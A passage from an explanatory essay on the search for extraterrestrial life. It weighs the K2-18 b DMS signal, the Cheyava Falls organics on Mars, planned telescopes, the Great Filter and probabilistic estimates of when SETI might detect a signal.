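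Even a confirmed detection of DMS would not settle whether life produced it. Madhusudhan and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have made it without life, by passing ultraviolet light or electric discharges through mixtures of methane and hydrogen sulphide. DMS breaks down quickly, so something must keep replacing it, which counts in its favour as a biosignature. But *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) points out that such gases could build up under the weak ultraviolet light of a quiet red dwarf, and *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether DMS could form on these planets without life.

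Astronomers also don't know whether K2-18 b has an ocean. Its density fits either a water ocean under a thin atmosphere or a magma ocean under a thick one. Hu (2025), in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST*, favours a water-rich planet. But a liquid ocean cool enough for life would also need clouds or haze that reflect at least half of the starlight.

More observations could settle whether the gas is there, but only slowly. Luque and colleagues estimated that, if the features are as weak as their combined fit suggests, it would take about 26 transits, with a standard deviation of 13, to distinguish them from a flat line at 3 sigma. JWST can typically observe four transits of K2-18 b a year, so 26 would take more than six years. Of the ten planets in the 2026 survey, only TOI-270 d has another mid-infrared transit scheduled.

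### The Cheyava Falls rock

The Martian evidence comes from Cheyava Falls, a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in an ancient river channel at Jezero crater. Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) describes tiny "leopard spots" of minerals mixed with organic carbon, a pattern that microbes on Earth can leave when they consume organic matter. In *Nature* in September 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues identified the minerals as probably vivianite (an iron phosphate) and greigite (an iron sulphide).

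NASA announced the find as a potential biosignature, which, as Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) notes, is not a detection of life. There is no sigma figure comparable to the one for K2-18 b, and one would not help much, because the dispute is about how the spots formed, not whether they are there. Iron and sulphur compounds can react with organic matter without microbes. Some of those reactions need heat, and Hurowitz and colleagues saw no sign that the rock had been hot, which counts somewhat in favour of life. But *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* states that researchers must evaluate the non-living routes before they draw any biological conclusion.

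The evidence for organic carbon became much stronger in June 2026. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) reported hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the most robust such result in the crater. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) explained that the carbon could have come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only samples brought back to Earth can settle the matter. Laboratories could, for instance, measure the isotopes of carbon, iron and sulphur in individual spots far more precisely than a rover can.

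Nobody has a firm plan to fetch Perseverance's samples from Mars. Congress ended support for NASA's return programme in January 2026, and as of August no approved mission had replaced it (Brown, 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). In November NASA began looking for new ways to return the samples (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). Wicho (2026), in *El Congreso de los Estados Unidos cancela a todos los efectos*, thinks China is now most likely to return Martian rock first. That would be valuable, but a Chinese mission would collect its own samples and leave the Cheyava Falls core on Mars. That core is the best candidate for Stofan's definitive evidence, and the main obstacle to returning it is a lack of money.

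### The next telescopes, and what finding nothing would mean

Fox gives dates for four of the observatories in the table. The other two are still proposals.

| Observatory | Date | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Roman (NASA) | launched August 2026, main surveys from 2027 | about 100,000 new planets |
| Plato (ESA) | launch in early 2027 | rocky planets of Sun-like stars |
| Extremely Large Telescope (Chile) | first light in 2029 | oxygen on planets of nearby red dwarfs, with a planned instrument |
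| Ariel (ESA) | launch in 2031 | atmospheres of about 1,000 planets |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory (NASA) | no firm date | water and oxygen on Earth-like planets of Sun-like stars |
| LIFE (space interferometer) | no firm date | mid-infrared spectra of Earth-like planets |

A researcher quoted by Hughes says Ariel will launch in 2029, so its launch date is less certain than the table suggests. Roman and Plato will mostly find planets for other telescopes to examine. The real tests for oxygen will come later and cover few planets. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) cites a best-case estimate that the Extremely Large Telescope could check up to 19 Earth-like candidates in ten years. Even if that survey began at first light, it would not end until 2039, in the middle of Rees's period.

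Angerhausen and colleagues asked how much astronomers could learn if such surveys found no life at all. Suppose that a fraction f of suitable planets have a detectable feature, such as oxygen. The chance that N randomly chosen planets all lack it is

(1 − f)^N

If f were 20 per cent, the chance of finding no life would fall below one in a thousand after 31 planets, and if f were 10 per cent, after 66. Angerhausen and colleagues recommend about 40 and 80, because even people who began with an optimistic view of f would then reach similar limits. The planned surveys are smaller. If the Habitable Worlds Observatory tested 17 planets for oxygen and found none, f could still be as high as 26 per cent at the same level of confidence. The smaller design of LIFE would examine about six planets, which would raise the limit to 57 per cent.

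These limits assume that astronomers never misread a planet. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the planets they examine, the upper limit can't fall below 40 per cent, however many they observe. A misreading rate of 5 per cent weakens the result more than a sample in which half the planets are of the wrong type, because a larger survey can compensate for irrelevant planets but not for misreadings. The dispute over K2-18 b shows how hard it may be to avoid misreadings. The surveys would also miss life that doesn't alter its planet's atmosphere, such as microbes deep underground.

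Finding no life on 80 planets, even with flawless observations, would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. Rees says the galaxy could have around a billion Earth-sized planets at the right distance from their stars. If fewer than 10 per cent of them have life, there could still be almost 100 million inhabited planets.

### Would microbes answer Fermi?

Finding simple life on another world would not answer Fermi's question, which was about the absence of visitors. It would support a high value for fl, the Drake equation's factor for the origin of life, but Webb had already set fl to 1, so his estimate of N would not change. The discovery would make the paradox harder to resolve for anyone who had explained the silence by supposing that life hardly ever starts.

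The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this thought in *Where Are They?*, a 2008 essay in which he hoped that the search for life on Mars would find nothing. He argued that because no civilisation has spread across the galaxy, despite the billions of planets where one might have begun, at least one step from dead matter to such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson had named this barrier the Great Filter.

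If the filter is the origin of life or a later step that our ancestors took, we have been very lucky and may have a long future. If it lies ahead of us, nearly all civilisations at our stage destroy themselves or otherwise fail to spread, and we should expect the same. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, because it would have done so twice around one star. It would then be more likely that the filter is a later step, perhaps one we haven't reached. Bostrom thought that fossils of complex creatures would be worse news than microbes, since they would make more of the steps behind us less likely to be the filter. The science writer Matt Ridley has applied similar reasoning to K2-18 b.

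A small calculation shows how strong the effect might be. Suppose that exactly one step is the filter. Give a 50 per cent chance that it is the origin of life, 30 per cent that it is a later step we have already passed, such as the appearance of complex cells, and 20 per cent that it lies ahead. Suppose also that Mars had a 10 per cent chance of producing detectable life of its own if life starts easily, but only 0.1 per cent if the origin of life is the filter. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the filter lies ahead, once we find independent life, is

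(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.40

The table also shows what happens if we find life but can't tell where it began, assuming a 5 per cent chance that Mars has detectable life because microbes travelled between it and Earth.

| Position of the filter | Before the search | Independent life found | Life of unknown origin found | No life found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | 1% | 26% | 53% |
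| Later step, already passed | 30% | 59% | 44% | 28% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 40% | 30% | 19% |

With these numbers, finding independent life on Mars would double the chance that the filter lies ahead of us. Finding a sterile Mars, the good news Bostrom hoped for, would lower that chance by only one percentage point, because Mars could easily be lifeless even if life is common elsewhere.

The most practical objection is that life may have travelled between Mars and Earth. Impacts have knocked rocks off Mars, and some have landed on Earth as meteorites. If microbes survived such a journey early in the solar system's history, life on the two planets could have a single origin, and we would learn little about how easily life starts from finding it on both. Living Martian microbes with a completely different biochemistry would be good evidence of a second origin. A rock billions of years old might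 preserve signs of life but not enough chemistry to show whether that life had a separate origin. Life on K2-18 b would be much more informative, because microbes are very unlikely to have crossed the 124 light years between it and Earth.

Another reply is that Bostrom's argument need not make our future look bad, because many difficult steps separate microbes from radio telescopes. Angerhausen and colleagues similarly say that abundant simple life without complex or intelligent life would indicate a filter at multicellularity, intelligence or technology. Somebody who shares Rees's view that intelligence required a series of unlikely events might start with a 49 per cent probability that the filter is at one of those steps and a 1 per cent probability that it is in our future. Finding independent Martian life would then raise the probability of a future filter only to about 2 per cent, because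 most of the probability would move to steps we have already passed.

One can also reject the filter altogether. If civilisations often survive for a long time but have no wish to settle other stars, the absence of settlers in our solar system does not mean that they die young, and finding microbes on Mars would be no reason to fear for ourselves. The small size of radio searches is not enough to reject the filter, because Bostrom's evidence is that nobody has filled the galaxy.

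## Whether the silence so far makes an early discovery likely

Webb has a similar objection to the idea that we haven't listened long enough. Evidence of other civilisations, whether visitors, probes or signals, has had billions of years to reach us, so he thinks observing for a few more decades is "missing the point". Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so 40 more years would lengthen the wait by about one part in 100 million.

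He is following Michael Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler, whose arguments Gray summarises. In 1975 Hart considered four kinds of explanation for the absence of aliens on Earth: they can't travel between stars, they choose not to come, they haven't had time, or they came and we don't see them now. He rejected all four and concluded that the galaxy has no other civilisations, so a large radio search was "probably a waste of time and money". In 1980 Tipler argued that self-copying machines about as intelligent as humans, travelling on present-day rockets, could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. Because none are here, Tipler thought that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe. Senator William Proxmire cited him in 1981 when he stopped NASA's SETI programme for the following year.

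Webb adds a figure. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations exist in the galaxy now. If they last for billions of years, they should have had the means to make themselves obvious to us long ago. If they are short-lived and have appeared at a steady rate, about 10 billion must have lived and died, and Webb doubts that not one of them left a visible record. He doesn't give a lifetime, but the figure presupposes one:

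total so far = number alive now × age of the galaxy / average lifetime

If 1,000 civilisations are alive now and the galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, a total of 10 billion civilisations over its history requires an average lifetime of about 1,000 years. If civilisations lasted a million years, the total would be 10 million.

If there have been ten billion civilisations and none has filled the galaxy, that is strong evidence against the view that civilisations often settle other stars. If each had even a one-in-a-million chance of filling the galaxy, we would expect 10,000 of them to have done so. For none to have succeeded, the chance must be below about three in ten billion, at 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that civilisations succeed or fail independently, which would be wrong if they all failed for the same reason, such as interstellar travel being impossible.

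The figure matters much less for signals. A radio signal leaves the galaxy within about 100,000 years, so if one new civilisation appears each year, only the most recent 100,000 or so could have signals still crossing it. Nobody on Earth could have recorded one before the twentieth century. Webb's objection is therefore strong for settlements and long-lasting artefacts, but weak for the broadcasts that most SETI projects look for.

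### Bears and unproved assumptions

In the lecture where he gave his dates, Shostak called the paradox "a very big extrapolation from a very local observation". He said that there are no bears in his backyard, though they have had plenty of time to get there, and that this doesn't mean bears don't exist.

The comparison works only if aliens resemble bears, which mostly stay in suitable habitat. Hart and Tipler had in mind something that keeps spreading, as rats do. If rats had been able to reach the yard for millions of years and there was no trace of them, Shostak would have better reason to doubt that rats existed.

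*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* gives a better version of the reply. Humans can cross the Earth in days and have had aircraft for decades, so the journey takes about a ten-thousandth of the time available. Crossing the galaxy would take a few million years, which is a broadly similar fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet most places on Earth show no obvious sign of humans. Even if we claim only that the solar system contains no alien machines, rather than that nobody has settled Earth, the claim is quite uncertain because astronomers have hardly looked for such machines.

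Gray challenges the argument's premises that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the hundred billion or more colonised worlds, and that the galaxy would then stay colonised for millions or billions of years. Nobody has established any of these. Fermi seems to have doubted that interstellar travel was feasible. York recalled him suggesting that it might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it.

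Gray is right that Hart and Tipler proved nothing, but uncertain premises can still lend a conclusion some support. If each of the four premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 66 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 6 per cent. The strength of the objection depends on these probabilities, which we have little basis for estimating.

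Gray also points out that two hundred years ago people could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs. People have since dug up a great deal of evidence of them. But this reply, like the one about bears, shows only that aliens may exist even though we have seen no sign of them. Neither reply gives a reason to expect a discovery soon, since the nearest bear may live a thousand miles from Shostak's yard.

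### How much astronomers have searched

The other part of the defence is that the search has been tiny. Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar modelled the search space in eight dimensions and set limits on each.

| Dimension | Range that a complete search would cover |
|---|---|
| Position (three dimensions) | the whole sky, out to 10,000 parsecs (33,000 light years) |
| Sensitivity | enough to detect an Arecibo-like 10¹³ watts at any of those distances |
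| Central frequency | 10 MHz to 115 GHz |
| Width of the signal | up to 20 MHz |
| Repetition | from continuous to once a year |
| Polarisation | all |

"How Much SETI Has Been Done?" leaves out a ninth dimension, modulation, because transmitters could vary their signals in too many ways to put on a scale. Its "haystack", the range of possible signals to search, contains only signals of constant strength whose frequency drifts slightly.

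The size of the haystack depends strongly on these limits. Doubling the maximum distance makes it 32 times as large, because the volume of space grows with the cube of the distance and the sensitivity needed to detect the same transmitter grows with the square.

Wright and colleagues then estimated how much of the haystack each major radio survey had covered, and the total was 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, enough to fill a large hot tub. About five-sixths of the total came from two surveys with the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia. These surveys took only a few hours because the telescope sees so much sky at once.

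Jill Tarter and colleagues had earlier compared the search to a single glass of water. In *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020–2030*, Margot, Croft and colleagues (2019) place that glass in the middle of a range from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether one assumes that a transmitter lasts for 100 years or for 3 billion.

If the fraction is this small, we can infer very little from the silence. Breakthrough Listen's survey of 692 stars, treated as a search of space in general, could not rule out a network of one-megawatt transmitters only 0.9 light years apart, all broadcasting continuously in every direction.

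This defence has a drawback, because the smaller the fraction searched, the further away a complete search is. Covering the whole haystack would take about 57 doublings of the volume searched by 2018. That would take 86 years at Shostak's rate of one doubling every 18 months, or 143 years at the rate Drake's repeat of his own experiment suggests, one every two and a half years. Growth could hardly stay exponential for so long, since a telescope that already sees the whole sky can't see twice as much of it. Margot and colleagues expect the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, to have about 500 times the search volume of existing 100-metre dishes, which is about nine doublings.

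A detection could take far fewer than 57 doublings, because astronomers need to search the whole haystack only to prove that it contains no needles. If a million needles were scattered through it at random, finding the first would take about 20 fewer doublings. The haystack also includes vast regions of interstellar space where nobody has a particular reason to expect a transmitter. The survey of 692 stars covered less than a millionth of a trillionth of the haystack, but it would have detected any continuous, narrowband signal from those stars between 1.1 and 1.9 GHz and above about 5 × 10¹² watts.

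If civilisations tend to send signals of that kind, the search is much further along than the hot tub comparison suggests, but the silence from the stars already observed is also stronger evidence that such civilisations are rare. An optimist therefore can't consistently explain the silence by how little has been searched and also predict an early discovery from how thoroughly the nearby stars have been searched.

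### What past failure implies

If we count all past searching as one unit of effort, and r is the expected number of detections per unit, then the chance of at least one detection in k more units is 1 − exp(−rk). We don't know r, so we have to average this chance over the values r might have, giving less weight to those that would have made past failure unlikely.

Suppose that before the searches began every value of r was equally likely. The chance of success is then

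k / (1 + k)

If future effort is nine times all past effort, this gives 90 per cent.

Suppose instead that r is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that it is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, and that it could be as low as one ten-billionth. The chance of success is then approximately

ln(1 + k) / 22.4

For k = 9 this is only 10 per cent. The table also includes a compromise that spreads the probability evenly over the square root of r.

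| Future effort as a multiple of past effort (k) | Every rate equally likely | Even over the square root | Even over orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 3% |
| 9 | 90% | 68% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 97% | 31% |

Margot and colleagues expected the number of stars searched to grow at least a hundredfold between 2020 and 2030, roughly corresponding to k = 99. Every column uses the same evidence, which is that past searches found nothing. The optimism therefore comes from the prior, the probabilities someone assigns before looking at the evidence.

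Treating every rate as equally likely assumes, before any observations, that a rate below 0.01 is a hundred times less likely than a rate below 1. Spreading the probability over orders of magnitude seems more reasonable, because r is the product of several factors, some of which we don't know even to within a factor of a thousand. The figure of 10 per cent is only rough, though, because it depends on the lowest rate allowed. For k = 9, the chance rises to 36 per cent if r can't be lower than one thousandth, and falls to 5 per cent if r can be as low as 10⁻²⁰.

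The more optimistic prior also allows a forecaster to be wrong repeatedly without losing confidence. After each failure, the formula again gives a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the total effort so far has doubled. Shostak didn't derive his dates this way, but they have moved in much the same manner.

Repeated failure should eventually count against a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. Under that prior, a hundredfold expansion of the search would have a 1 per cent chance of finding nothing, compared with 79 per cent under a prior that spreads the probability over orders of magnitude. Finding nothing would therefore favour the second, more pessimistic prior by a factor of about 80.

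### If no signal has reached Earth

More search effort helps only if there is a signal to detect. In *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, Grimaldi (2023) considers the possibility that no artificial signal has crossed the Earth since searches began. Even a perfect search would then have found nothing.

In the basic version of his model, a transmitter broadcasts in all directions for a while and then stops. Its signal fills an expanding shell, whose thickness is the length of the broadcast multiplied by the speed of light, and Earth can receive the signal only while the shell is passing. Grimaldi distributes the transmitters like the stars in the galaxy's disc and assumes that new broadcasts start at a constant rate, Γ. If Earth is in a gap between shells, the chance that the gap lasts longer than a time t is

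exp(−Γt)

for gaps of up to about 62,000 years. The length of the broadcasts cancels out of the calculation, which is fortunate because nobody knows it.

A gap of at least 60 years makes high broadcast rates unlikely. Grimaldi used the same three kinds of prior as the table above, with a minimum rate of one broadcast per 100,000 years. With 95 per cent probability, the galaxy produces fewer than about five broadcasts per century on the most optimistic prior, three on the compromise and one on the most pessimistic, which are limits close to the rate of supernovae in our galaxy.

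The median wait until the next signal reaches us is 60, 170 or 1,800 years, respectively. The 60-year figure comes from k/(1 + k) again, with k now measuring time instead of effort. Another 60 years would make k equal to 1, which gives a probability of one half. Even on that prior, there is a 20 per cent chance of waiting more than 240 years. Better telescopes can't shorten these waits, and a detection would probably take longer, because astronomers might miss the signal when it came.

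Narrow beams make little difference. If half of all broadcasts are beams 2 arcminutes wide, pointing in random directions, nearly all the beams miss Earth. As a result, the upper limits on the rate roughly double, but the waiting times under the two more optimistic priors hardly change.

If Webb's 1,000 short-lived civilisations each broadcast in all directions throughout their lives, about one new broadcast would start each year, 20 times Grimaldi's highest limit, and about 1,000 signals would be crossing Earth at any moment. If such civilisations exist, our searches must be missing their signals.

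Grimaldi leaves open whether signals are reaching us. If they are, a better search could find one at any time, but if they aren't, we can only wait. He therefore asks whether SETI should rely more on data that telescopes collect for other purposes and less on dedicated telescope time.

### If some civilisations expand

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is more discouraging. Robin Hanson, who named the Great Filter, and his colleagues assume that a few civilisations expand, and work out what this implies about the rest. They call a civilisation "loud" if it expands fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the regions it controls. All others are "quiet", including any that only send radio signals.

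"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If life must pass n very unlikely steps to reach our stage, the chance of completing them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With the paper's middle estimate of n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so we would expect most civilisations to arise in the distant future.

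Loud civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because once they have filled a region, nobody like us can arise there and see an empty sky. Another explanation is that planets of small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, but Hanson and colleagues calculate that this would have to rule out nearly all such stars, not just make them less suitable.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" fits a model of alien expansion to the number of hard steps in Earth's history, today's date and the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. It estimates that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and expand at more than half the speed of light, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, we don't see them because they travel only a little behind their own light, so they have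 already reached most of the places where they would be visible.

The prospects for SETI depend on how many quiet civilisations there are for each loud one. For us to expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's whole history, this ratio must exceed 10,000. To expect one that is active now, it must exceed 10 million if quiet civilisations last a million years. The required ratio is proportional to the number of active civilisations and inversely proportional to their lifetime. Drake's figure of 10,000 civilisations would therefore require a ratio of about 100 billion, and Webb's 1,000 civilisations, with lifetimes of only 1,000 years, would require about 10 trillion.

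Ratios like these mean that almost no civilisation ever becomes loud, which is hard to reconcile with optimism about our own future. In a Twitter poll by one co-author, the median answer for humanity was a ratio of about 2.5, or a 40 per cent chance that our descendants will expand. A SETI optimist could reply that such polls are worthless and that expansion may be far harder than it looks. They could also appeal to the self-indication assumption, a rule of probability that favours hypotheses under which more observers exist. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption favours higher ratios.

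*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would notice expansion. If machines can spread without much changing the appearance of the regions they occupy, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Wright and colleagues describe a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, but a civilisation that used much less could have escaped notice. According to the 2026 paper, the Hanson model still limits how many expanding civilisations there can be.

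Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes could be subtle. In that case, expansion could be slower than they estimate, and the borders of alien regions might appear as long circular arcs across the sky. Astronomers could look for such arcs now, but the model gives no date by which to expect a discovery.
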